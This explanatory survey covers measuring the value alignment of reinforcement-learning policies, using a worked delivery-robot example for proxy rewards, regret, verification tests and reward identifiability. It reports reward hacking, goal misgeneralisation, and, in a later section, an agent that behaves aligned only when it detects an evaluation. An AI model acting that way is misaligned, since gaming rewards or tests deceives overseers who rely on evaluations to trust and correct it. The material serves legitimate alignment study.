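# Measuring the value alignment of learned policies and the resilience of reward-learning methods

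## Policies, intended outcomes and what has to be measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. The reward stands in for something a person wanted, such as a clean floor or a delivered parcel. Value alignment here means that the agent's behaviour serves what the person wanted, and it can fail even when training has worked perfectly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt, so the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

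Anyone evaluating a finished agent wants to know how much of the intended outcome it delivers. To choose between methods for producing rewards, they also need to know whether the results hold up when a stronger optimiser trains on the reward, when a new agent trains on it from scratch, when the environment changes, when the people giving feedback make mistakes, or when something breaks and the system has to recover. Both tasks need a standard to measure against, but a full statement of what the person wanted rarely exists. If it did, the designer would have used it as the reward.

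### States, actions and return

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands and whether it holds a parcel. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions up to the end of the run. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, adds the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

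A reward function R assigns a number to each state (some authors attach it to state-action pairs or to whole trajectories). The return of a trajectory adds these numbers up, and later rewards count for less:

$$G = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and normally below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now and as 7.29 three steps later. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, one policy can produce many different trajectories, and its expected return is the average over them:

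$$V_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

A policy is optimal under R if no other policy has a higher expected return.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses separate notation for the environment and the reward function R. This separation is worth adopting because the same policy in the same environment can have different expected returns under different reward functions. The formalism defines optimal behaviour once R is given, but, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out, it does not specify where R comes from.

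### A one-step delivery robot

A hypothetical delivery robot makes one decision, how to drive, and the trip then ends in one of four outcomes. The owner considers a safe, unhurried delivery and a fast one equally good, and a crash very bad. The designer knows that customers like speed and has never seen the robot crash, so the proxy reward adds a bonus for speed and subtracts only a little for a crash.

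| Outcome | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe delivery | 10 | 10 |
| Fast delivery | 10 | 12 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | −50 | −5 |

Four policies are available. The careful policy always delivers safely. The hurried policy delivers fast on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%. The parked policy never leaves the depot, and the crashing policy always crashes. Because there is only one step, a policy's expected return is the probability-weighted average of the rewards of its outcomes, without discounting.

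| Policy | Expected intended return | Expected proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 |
| Hurried | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−5) = 10.3 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashing | −50 | −5 |

Training on the proxy selects the hurried policy. A developer who watches only the proxy return sees it rise from 10 with careful driving to 10.3, while the intended return drops from 10 to 4.

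The proxy ranks deliveries above idling and idling above crashing, as the owner does, and its ordering differs only in breaking a tie in favour of speed. Its two errors, the speed bonus and the mild crash penalty, change which policy scores higher only when combined. With the speed bonus and the owner's crash penalty, the hurried policy earns 10.8 − 5 = 5.8, and with the mild crash penalty and no bonus it earns 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Both scores are below the careful policy's. This interaction would be hard to notice by inspecting the proxy one outcome at a time.

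### Where the fault can lie

The intended reward, the proxy reward and the trained policy are separate objects, and any one of them can be wrong while the other two are right. The intended reward is by definition what the owner wants, but an evaluator has to write it down to measure against it, and the written version can be mistaken. Suppose the evaluator records −50 for a crash, but the owner, on reflection, would say −100. With the owner's value, the hurried policy's intended return is 9 − 10 = −1, so a robot that never leaves the depot is now the better of the two.

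Faults in the proxy lead to reward hacking, in which optimising the proxy lowers the intended return, as with the hurried robot. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy pursues something else once conditions differ from training, even if the reward is perfect. In their example, the video game CoinRun, agents trained to collect a coin often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin when testers had moved it. A delivery robot could fail in the same way if every customer in training lived at the end of the street.

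*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its approach on this split, separating learning what to achieve (the reward) from learning how to achieve it (the policy), so that the alignment of each can be examined separately. The remedies also differ. A more capable learner may fix a policy that pursues a good reward clumsily, but it can make things worse when the reward is flawed. With the delivery robot's proxy, a clumsy learner might settle on careful driving, while a better one would find the hurried policy. Ji and colleagues concede that the line can be hard to draw in practice. When a language model trained to be helpful and harmless gives a detailed harmful answer, the policy may have generalised badly, or the people who labelled the training data may have scored such answers highly because they looked helpful.

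### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour for a given reward. It takes demonstrations, assumes they are optimal or nearly so, and looks for the reward behind them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes one common response, the maximum-entropy method. It models the demonstrator as producing a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(w·f(τ)), where f(τ) lists features of the trajectory (such as minutes late or crashes) and w holds their weights, and it picks the weights that make the demonstrations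 most likely. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their learner performs close to the expert under the expert's reward, even though it may never recover that reward, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The assumption that demonstrations are optimal can also fail. A person teaching a robot to make coffee slows down and explains things, which helps the robot learn but is not the best way to make coffee. The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proves that expert demonstration is in general not the best way to teach.

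Pairwise comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but cannot perform. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network fitted a reward r̂ to the answers while the agent trained on the current estimate, and new clips of the agent went back for comparison. The link between reward and answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² as

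$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters, much as a difference in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game. If the totals are 12 for a fast delivery and 10 for a safe one, the model predicts that people choose the fast clip 88% of the time; the owner, who is indifferent, would choose it half the time. Large differences are harder to infer from choices, because a gap of 15 between safe delivery and crash (the proxy's gap) and a gap of 60 (the owner's) both predict that practically everyone rejects the crash. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps every prediction at 95%. The model remains standard. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as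 the canonical basis for reward models, and *PrefMoE* (2026) uses it for robot-style trajectory segments.

A hand-written reward can also be treated as evidence of what its designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. The probability that she chooses proxy weights w̃ when the true weights are w* is proportional to exp(β·E[w*·φ(ξ)]). Here φ(ξ) holds the features of a trajectory ξ, the expectation is over the trajectories of a robot that optimises the proxy in the training environment, and β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over possible true rewards. If the delivery robot's designer imagined only an empty yard, where nothing can crash, penalties of −5 and −50 would have produced the same behaviour, so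 the robot can learn almost nothing from the −5. The method was tested in a grid world with no lava in the training map and 5% lava in the test map. Robots that followed the proxy literally drove into the lava. Those that inferred a distribution of rewards and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it, though less reliably when they had to use a terrain classifier between the sensors and the reward. The proxies were simulated, not written by human designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

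*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes these methods in a single framework. It treats a demonstration, an answer to a comparison, a written proxy reward, and even pressing the off switch as choices from different sets of options. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with the option's value under that person's own reward. Because all these methods assume that people choose noisily but in line with a reward, systematic human error can mislead all of them.

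### Value under a reward function

"Value" has a technical meaning in this literature. Brown and colleagues define value alignment with respect to a reward function. A robot is exactly value aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under that person's reward, and approximately aligned if the shortfall in return stays within a set tolerance. The everyday word "value" is broader and includes fairness, honesty and what people owe to strangers. Because a reward function records what somebody wants and not whether they ought to want it, a policy can score perfectly against a reward that most people would find objectionable.

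Moral values also come from many people, and they conflict. A customer who loses little if the robot crashes might sincerely hold the values in the designer's proxy, 12 for speed and −5 for a crash, which make the hurried policy best. A pedestrian who gets no parcel might assign −50 to a crash and 0 to everything else, so that the careful and parked policies tie at 0 and the hurried one has an expected return of −5. The owner prefers careful driving to hurried, and hurried to parked. Every policy has a well-defined expected return under each person's values, but these returns don't determine whose values should count. Averaging them still requires a moral choice about how much weight to give each person.

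Leike and colleagues consider a single agent with a single user, and leave out questions such as whose preferences an agent should follow and when it should disobey. This is a reasonable way to make the technical problem tractable, but it limits what evaluators can conclude from a good score when a system serves many people. Ji and colleagues warn that a single reward model may struggle to represent the values of a diverse society.

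### Robustness and resilience

A policy that does well under normal conditions may do badly when conditions change. Robustness is how little performance falls when this happens, and resilience is how well a system limits a loss after a disturbance and recovers from it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by when the disturbance acts. For robustness, they average the return over runs in which the disturbance persists, such as noise in the agents' observations or interference with their actions. For resilience, they start the run in a state that a disturbance has already altered, then let the system continue without further disturbance. A power grid is robust if it keeps running steadily through sensor noise, and resilient if it restores supply after an earthquake. Neither property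 guarantees the other, since a policy can cope with constant noise and still fail from an unusual starting state because it seldom met such states in training.

Suppose that rain doubles the hurried robot's crash rate to 20% and makes the careful one crash in 2% of trips. The hurried policy's intended return falls from 4 to −2 and the careful policy's from 10 to 8.8, so the careful policy is more robust to rain. A one-step robot has no time to recover, so to illustrate resilience, suppose instead that two robots each make one delivery a day. A flooded street cuts each robot's average return from 10 to 4. One is back at 10 the next morning, and the other takes a week. They are equally robust to the flood, but the one that recovers faster is more resilient. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) makes the same comparison for computer systems under attack. If two systems lose the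 same amount of performance, the one that has regained more of it after a given period is more resilient.

Authors do not keep to these meanings. According to *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024), researchers have often used "robustness", "resilience", "stability" and "reliability" interchangeably. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports a definition of robustness as "the resilience to perturbations". In *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), which deals with critical infrastructure, robustness is one of the capacities that make up resilience. "Robustness" also has more than one meaning within a single field. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which discusses the European Union's AI Act, notes that computer-vision researchers have used it for plain accuracy on held-out images as well as for resistance to deliberate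 attack. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) finds that it gives no method for quantifying robustness and does not address resilience.

Whether a group of agents counts as resilient can depend on the definition used. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) counts both absorbing a shock and recovering from it, so a group that is barely disrupted scores well even though it has little to recover from. Li and colleagues begin measuring after the shock. Under their definition, the same group could score poorly if it were placed directly in a badly disturbed state that it would normally have avoided.

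## Regret and short tests of a finished policy

Careful driving earns the delivery robot's owner 10 on average, and hurried driving earns 4. The shortfall of 6 is the hurried policy's regret. For any intended reward R and policy π,

$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

where V* is the expected return of the best policy under R. Regret is zero when the policy is optimal and positive otherwise. Researchers who study learning from demonstrations often call the same quantity policy loss or expected value difference, as in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

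The best policy has to come from a stated set. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares a policy with the best one in a chosen class, picked with full knowledge of the environment. If the delivery robot's brakes were too poor for careful driving, the hurried policy would be the best available and its regret would be 0, even though one trip in ten would still end in a crash. Zero regret means that no available policy does better, but the outcome can still be bad.

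### Putting regret on a scale

Raw regret comes in whatever units the reward happens to use. Multiplying every intended reward by 100 leaves the owner's preferences unchanged but raises the hurried policy's regret to 600, so a tolerance of 5, say, has no fixed meaning. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide regret by the gap between the best policy and one that picks its actions uniformly at random:

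$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{rand}}}$$

A delivery robot that chose uniformly at random among its four policies would earn (10 + 4 + 0 − 50)/4 = −9 on average. Careful driving earns 19 more than that, and the hurried policy earns 6 less than careful driving, so the hurried policy's normalised regret is 6/19, or 0.32. Dividing instead by 60, the gap between the best and worst policies, gives 0.10.

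| Policy | Regret | Divided by best-to-worst gap (60) | Divided by best-to-random gap (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurried | 6 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Parked | 10 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Crashing | 60 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

Both scales depend on alternatives that the robot never takes. If the robot had a second way to crash, equally bad, the random policy's return would fall to −17.2 and the hurried policy's normalised regret would drop from 0.32 to 0.22. If instead the worst possible outcome were an explosion worth −1,000, the hurried policy's regret would be 0.006 on the best-to-worst scale. Researchers who report normalised regret therefore have to say what they normalised it by, and preferably give the raw returns too.

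The random baseline is common. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) scores the random policy 0 and the optimal policy 1, and counts anything above 0.9 as near optimal. The hurried policy would score 0.68 on that scale. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same convention on standard robot simulations, with reference returns taken from earlier work. For a simulated four-legged walker, the random policy has a return of about −70 and the "optimal" one 3,942, so a return of 3,000 becomes 0.77. Nobody can compute the true optimum for most tasks of this size. If the reference policy is not optimal, the score overstates how well a policy does, and a policy that beats the reference scores above 1.

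### Every state or the average start

Evaluators also have to decide where the policy starts. Brown and colleagues use a strict rule. A policy π is ε-value aligned in an environment if

$$V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where V(s) is the expected return when the run starts in s. Exact value alignment is the case ε = 0. Other work averages the loss over the states in which runs normally begin. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, measures regret as

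$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho}\left[V_R^{*}(s_0) - V_R^{\pi}(s_0)\right]$$

where ρ gives the probability of each starting state.

Suppose the delivery robot drives carefully in dry weather but hurries in rain, and that it rains on 5% of days. In rain the careful policy earns 8.8 and the hurried one earns −2, so the robot's regret is 10.8 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. Its average regret is 0.54. With a tolerance of 1, the robot passes a test of average regret but fails the every-state rule by a wide margin. The every-state rule is safer when failures cluster in rare situations, where they often matter most.

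A low average regret limits the regret in any one state, but only loosely. If the average is L, the regret in a state can be as high as L divided by the probability of starting there, here 0.54/0.05 = 10.8. Conversely, a policy that satisfies the every-state rule has an average regret of at most ε, however often it rains. The drawback of the every-state rule is that a robot can fail it because it would behave badly on a motorway that its route never touches.

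### Running the policy and questioning it

An evaluator who can score each trip by the intended reward can estimate a policy's value by running it many times. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how few samples are needed to decide whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold, with error probability at most δ. Measuring regret also requires an estimate of the best achievable return. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy certificates, which are upper limits on the current policy's regret that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A training program computes the limit from the data collected so far, and a developer can wait to deploy the policy until the limit falls below the tolerance. Both methods assume that the rewards in the data are the intended ones. If a certificate were computed from the delivery robot's proxy, the limit could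 fall below the tolerance for the hurried policy, because that policy has zero regret under the proxy.

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the direct approach to policies whose workings the evaluator cannot see. Its tests count a run as successful if the agent finishes the task, and they compare the run's safety cost with a budget set by the client. The experiments covered agents trained with four algorithms in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, and produced certificates at 90% confidence. They tested one policy from one training run for each combination of algorithm and environment. The certificates apply to those fixed policies, and another training run of the same algorithm could produce a policy that behaves differently.

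Running the policy is slow when failures are rare. A robot that crashes on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash, and an evaluator needs 299 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Brown and colleagues look for something closer to a driving test, a short set of questions that separates aligned from misaligned agents. They call the problem value alignment verification. From all available queries, the tester wants the smallest set T such that

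$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } \varepsilon\text{-aligned}) \le \delta_{\text{fpr}} \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{fail} \mid \varepsilon\text{-aligned}) \le \delta_{\text{fnr}}$$

The first condition limits false positives (misaligned agents that pass), and the second limits false negatives (aligned agents that fail). Stating both rates matters because a test can avoid all false positives by failing every agent, or all false negatives by passing every agent.

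A few questions can cover every situation only under assumptions about the agent. For exact verification, Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational, meaning it always takes an optimal action under its own reward. They also assume that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's reward. A short list of weights then determines the agent's behaviour in every situation.

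### From consistent rewards to aligned rewards

Three features describe the delivery robot's outcomes: whether it delivered, whether it was fast, and whether it crashed. The owner's weights are (10, 0, −50) and the proxy's are (10, 2, −5). The expected features are (1, 0, 0) for careful driving and (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) for hurried driving. Multiplying each expected feature by its weight and adding the results gives the returns calculated earlier.

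A natural first attempt is to collect all the weights under which the owner's best policy is optimal. This is the consistent reward set. For the delivery robot it contains every w for which careful driving scores at least as well as each alternative. In a task with many steps, the condition applies in each state s to every action a that is optimal for the human and every alternative b:

$$w^\top\left(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\right) \ge 0$$

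Here Φ(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of features after taking a in s and then following the human's optimal policy. Each condition restricts the weights to one side of a plane that divides the weight space in half, and the consistent set contains the weights that satisfy every condition.

Membership in this set does not prove alignment. The all-zero reward satisfies every condition, but an agent with that reward may crash as readily as drive carefully. The pedestrian's weights, (0, 0, −50), also do, but a robot with those weights might never leave the depot, which would give the owner a regret of 10.

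What the owner needs is the reverse guarantee, that every policy optimal for the robot is also optimal for the owner. Brown and colleagues get it by requiring strict inequalities between optimal and non-optimal actions, which leaves a region called the aligned reward polytope. Stacking the feature differences as the rows of a matrix Δ turns the test of a robot with weights w′ into one calculation:

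$$\Delta w' > 0$$

with every entry positive. When the human has a single best action in each state, the reasoning is short. If all entries are positive, then under the robot's own reward any departure from the human's policy lowers the return, so a rational robot follows that policy. If some entry is zero or negative, the robot can gain, or at least lose nothing, by departing from it.

For the delivery robot, the rows compare careful driving with hurrying, parking and crashing:

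$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.9 & -0.1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Weights w′ (delivered, fast, crashed) | Δw′ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner: (10, 0, −50) | (6, 10, 60) | pass |
| Designer's proxy: (10, 2, −5) | (−0.3, 10, 15) | fail |
| Pedestrian: (0, 0, −50) | (5, 0, 50) | fail |
| All zero: (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | fail |
| Milder robot: (5, 1, −20) | (1.6, 5, 25) | pass |

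The milder robot passes even though its weights are not proportional to the owner's, because both sets of weights lead to the same choice. This result holds only for this street. On a quieter street, where hurried driving crashes on 1% of trips, the row for hurrying becomes (0.01, −0.99, −0.01). Careful driving is still better for the owner by 0.6, but the milder robot's entry is −0.74, so it hurries.

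Adding the quiet street also shows how a test can be shortened. The old row for hurrying equals 10/11 of the new one plus 1/11 of the row for crashing. Any weights that pass the new row and the crashing row also pass the old row, so the tester can delete the old row. Linear programming finds such redundant rows in larger problems, where the full matrix may have a row for every non-optimal action in every state.

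### What to ask the agent

If the agent can report its weights, one request is enough for the calculation. If it can only report the reward of particular states, the tester needs one report per feature, from states whose feature vectors are linearly independent. For example, if a delivery robot reports 10 for a safe delivery, 12 for a safe delivery that is also fast and −5 for a crash, its weights are 10 for safe delivery, 2 for speed and −5 for crashing.

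The tester can also use reports of value, because the value of taking an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If an action is worth 19, the next state is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the immediate reward is 19 − 0.9 × 10 = 10. The tester recovers enough rewards this way to solve for the weights.

In a preference query, the tester asks which of two trajectories, or bundles of trajectories, the agent ranks higher. Each answer shows on which side of a plane the agent's weights lie. A tester can sometimes turn a row of Δ directly into a question. On the original street, the row for hurrying corresponds to a choice between 100 safe deliveries and a bundle of 90 fast deliveries and 10 crashes. The owner's reward gives 1,000 to the safe deliveries and 400 to the bundle. The proxy gives them 1,000 and 1,030, so this question alone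 is enough to identify the misaligned robot.

Testers who cannot pick such well-aimed questions can ask random ones. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that random preferences shrink the set of possible rewards exponentially in expectation. The number of questions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If each answer halved the set, seven answers would leave less than 1% of it. The remaining set can still contain misaligned rewards, so a test built from random questions generally produces some false positives.

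### Asking only what the agent would do

Many agents cannot report a reward or rank trajectories. A trained policy network may only output an action when given a state. Brown and colleagues consider three ways of choosing the states to ask about:

- The critical-states heuristic picks states where the best action is worth much more than the average action, on the view that mistakes there are expensive.
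- The machine-teaching heuristic finds a small set of demonstrations that would teach the human's reward to a learner, and asks the agent to act in the states those demonstrations visit.
- The polytope heuristic picks the states that produced the non-redundant rows of Δ.

The critical-states heuristic scores the delivery robot's two streets similarly. The best action beats the average by 19 on the original street and by 17.65 on the quiet one, mainly because the option of crashing lowers both averages. The polytope heuristic selects the quiet street, where the milder robot can be detected because it hurries.

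Passing such a test does not prove exact alignment, and Brown and colleagues prove that, in general, no test that uses only action queries can. An agent with an all-zero reward is rational whatever it does. It may happen to choose careful driving when asked about the quiet street and then crash on the other street. A single answer shows that the chosen action is among the agent's best, but not whether a worse action ties with it under the agent's reward. If the agent is not rational, its answer in one state gives no information about what it will do in another. A tester could verify a fixed, deterministic policy by asking about every state, but that test would not be short.

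### Two environments that stand in for all of them

The milder robot passed on one street and failed on another, so a tester needs to know how many environments to try. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a constant number of queries can verify ε-alignment in any environment, and that two purpose-built test environments are enough. The result is this strong because the tester has so much freedom.

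One way to build the pair of test environments is to use lotteries. The tester rescales the human's reward R so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. In every state s, the agent can either stay there permanently or enter a lottery that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. An agent that shares the human's reward is indifferent when p equals R(s). For a small margin η, the tester sets p to R(s) − η in one environment, where the agent should stay, and to R(s) + η in the other, where it should enter the lottery. If an agent's optimal policy makes both choices correctly in every state, its own rescaled reward must be within η of the human's in every state.

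This limits its regret in environments the tester never built. A difference of at most η per step changes any policy's return by at most η/(1 − γ), so the agent's best policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

under the human's reward. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10, the margin η has to be 0.05.

The owner's rescaled rewards are 1 for a delivery, 0.83 for idling and 0 for a crash. The owner therefore prefers idling to a gamble with a 78% chance of delivering and a 22% chance of crashing, but prefers the gamble if the chance of delivering rises to 88%. Rescaled the same way, the designer's proxy gives idling a reward of only 1/3, so a robot trained on it would take the gamble at 78% and fail the test.

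The argument depends on several demanding conditions. The tester must know the intended reward of every state, and those rewards must stay the same in every environment. The tester must also be free to design the transitions, including a machine that delivers a parcel or causes a crash with exact probabilities, which in practice confines the test to simulation. The agent must be rational in environments unlike any it trained in. An agent whose reward is constant can again pass by lucky tie-breaking, so the tester must exclude that case or require the agent to report ties. The test uses only two environments, but the tester needs the agent's complete policy in both, which means at least one answer per state in each.

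### Results with simulated and human preferences

Brown and colleagues tested their methods in grid worlds and in a driving simulator with continuous states. In the driving experiments, the human could leave their values implicit by comparing pairs of trajectories instead of writing down a reward. To take the test, the agent compared the same pairs. A comparison can be dropped if other comparisons already imply it, so a long list may reduce to a few questions.

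With synthetic preferences, the best driving tests classified every agent correctly. One of them needed only six questions, drawn from 100 elicited preferences. In simulation, the human's and the agent's rewards are both known, so it is clear which agents should pass. The assumptions of rationality and shared features are also easy to satisfy, so the perfect score shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

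In a small, informal pilot with real human labels, the test reached 72% accuracy. The researchers supplied the labels themselves and judged by eye which agents were aligned, so the errors could come from the test, the labels or those judgements. Accuracy also does not distinguish between failing an aligned agent and passing a misaligned one, and the test is much more dangerous if most of its errors are of the second kind.

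Noisy labels affect both kinds of error. Suppose a test has six questions, the human answers each one wrongly with probability 10%, independently, and the tester fails any agent that disagrees with the human even once. An agent whose answers are all correct passes only 53% of the time. Allowing one disagreement makes that agent more likely to pass, but it does the same for a misaligned agent that answers just one question wrongly.

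| Rule | Aligned agent fails | Misaligned agent with one wrong answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| No disagreements allowed | 47% | 6% |
| One disagreement allowed | 11% | 62% |

A better response is to ask the important questions several times, or to leave out questions where the human is nearly indifferent and likely to make mistakes. Repeating questions lengthens a test whose appeal was its brevity, and leaving them out makes the test less able to detect small differences.

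### When the assumptions fail

An agent can have the right reward and still plan badly. Suppose a robot has the owner's exact weights, but in its internal model of traffic, fast driving never causes crashes. It scores careful and hurried driving equally, at 10, and may hurry. If it hurries, it passes a check on its weights but has a regret of 6. An agent may also pursue a different goal in new settings, or report weights that have little to do with how it acts. Testing actions guards against some of these failures, but it brings back the problem of ties and untested states.

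Testing is harder when the agent can tell that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the policy depend on the interaction history and any other information available to the agent, which may include signs of an evaluation. A robot might drive carefully when an examiner is aboard and hurry otherwise. During the test it answers exactly as an aligned robot would, so adding questions helps only if some of them reach the robot without signs that it is being tested.

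A test can miss a misaligned reward if it shows features only in the combinations seen in training. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe a self-driving car trained on examples in which drivers always stopped for people walking dogs (*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, 2024). No dog ever appeared alone, so the examples fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs as well as they fit the intended reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs. The car would give the right answer under either reward if asked what it would do near a dog walker. The paper's method, REVEALE, has the agent explain its reward in such a situation by listing how much each feature contributes. If "dogs" contributes little, the human critic can see that the car might not stop for a stray dog. The agent then offers explanations from other candidate rewards, the critic ranks them,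 and the agent updates its reward.

For linear rewards, a single correct explanation from the critic is enough to recover the intended reward, because the explanation is the gradient of the reward with respect to the features, and the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. Critics who can only rank pairs of explanations provide less information. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that reducing the ambiguity by 99% takes about seven rankings of random pairs. In five proof-of-concept domains, the method predicted rankings in new situations more accurately than earlier reward-learning algorithms did. It still needs a critic who recognises the relevant features when they appear in an explanation. If the car's sensors do not distinguish a dog from a plastic bag, no explanation in terms of its features will reveal the problem.

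*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops the idea of a single true reward. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, samples requirements from a population, each with its own loss function, examples and pass threshold. The question is whether a system that satisfies the sampled requirements will also satisfy unseen ones from the same population. For a system that serves many people, this is a better fit than a single set of reward weights. The guarantee covers only the population that somebody assembled, and the framework does not establish whether that population represents what people want. For the delivery robot, a thousand requirements collected from customers might include none from pedestrians.

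Without simplifying assumptions, verification also becomes a hard computational problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. It also cites an argument that finite observations cannot generally certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. The short tests avoid these difficulties by assuming a rational agent and a linear reward. The same paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

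Recent work on language models tries to recover the reward weights when they cannot be obtained directly from the model. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the implicit objective of a model trained on human feedback as a separate reward network, then searches that network for features associated with reward hacking. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over objectives. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, paired its completions with those of the original model, and fitted a reward that was linear in features from a fixed text encoder. A toxicity classifier served as the true reward, so they could check the inferred reward against it.

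Bou and colleagues treat a steady narrowing of this distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. This evidence is weakened by their approximation, which keeps a separate spread for each weight and ignores correlations between weights. If two features always rise and fall together in the data, the completions can reveal only the sum of their weights. The spread for each weight still narrows as data accumulate, even though it remains unclear which feature the model responds to.

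## Why behaviour and feedback do not fix the intended reward

Regret and short verification tests both depend on the intended reward. If nobody has written it down, an evaluator has to infer it from what people do or which behaviour they prefer. Several rewards usually fit such evidence equally well, and often no amount of extra data would narrow them down to one. This is called partial identifiability.

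Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible for each common kind of data. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, such as an expert's behaviour. Unlimited data reveal f(R\*), where R\* is the intended reward, so a learner may settle on any R′ that produces the same data. Whether this matters depends on g, the thing the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as a best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

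$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

### Rewards that rank policies identically

In a fixed environment, three kinds of change to a reward preserve the ranking of policies. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The other two are easiest to describe when the reward depends on a transition, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.

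Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

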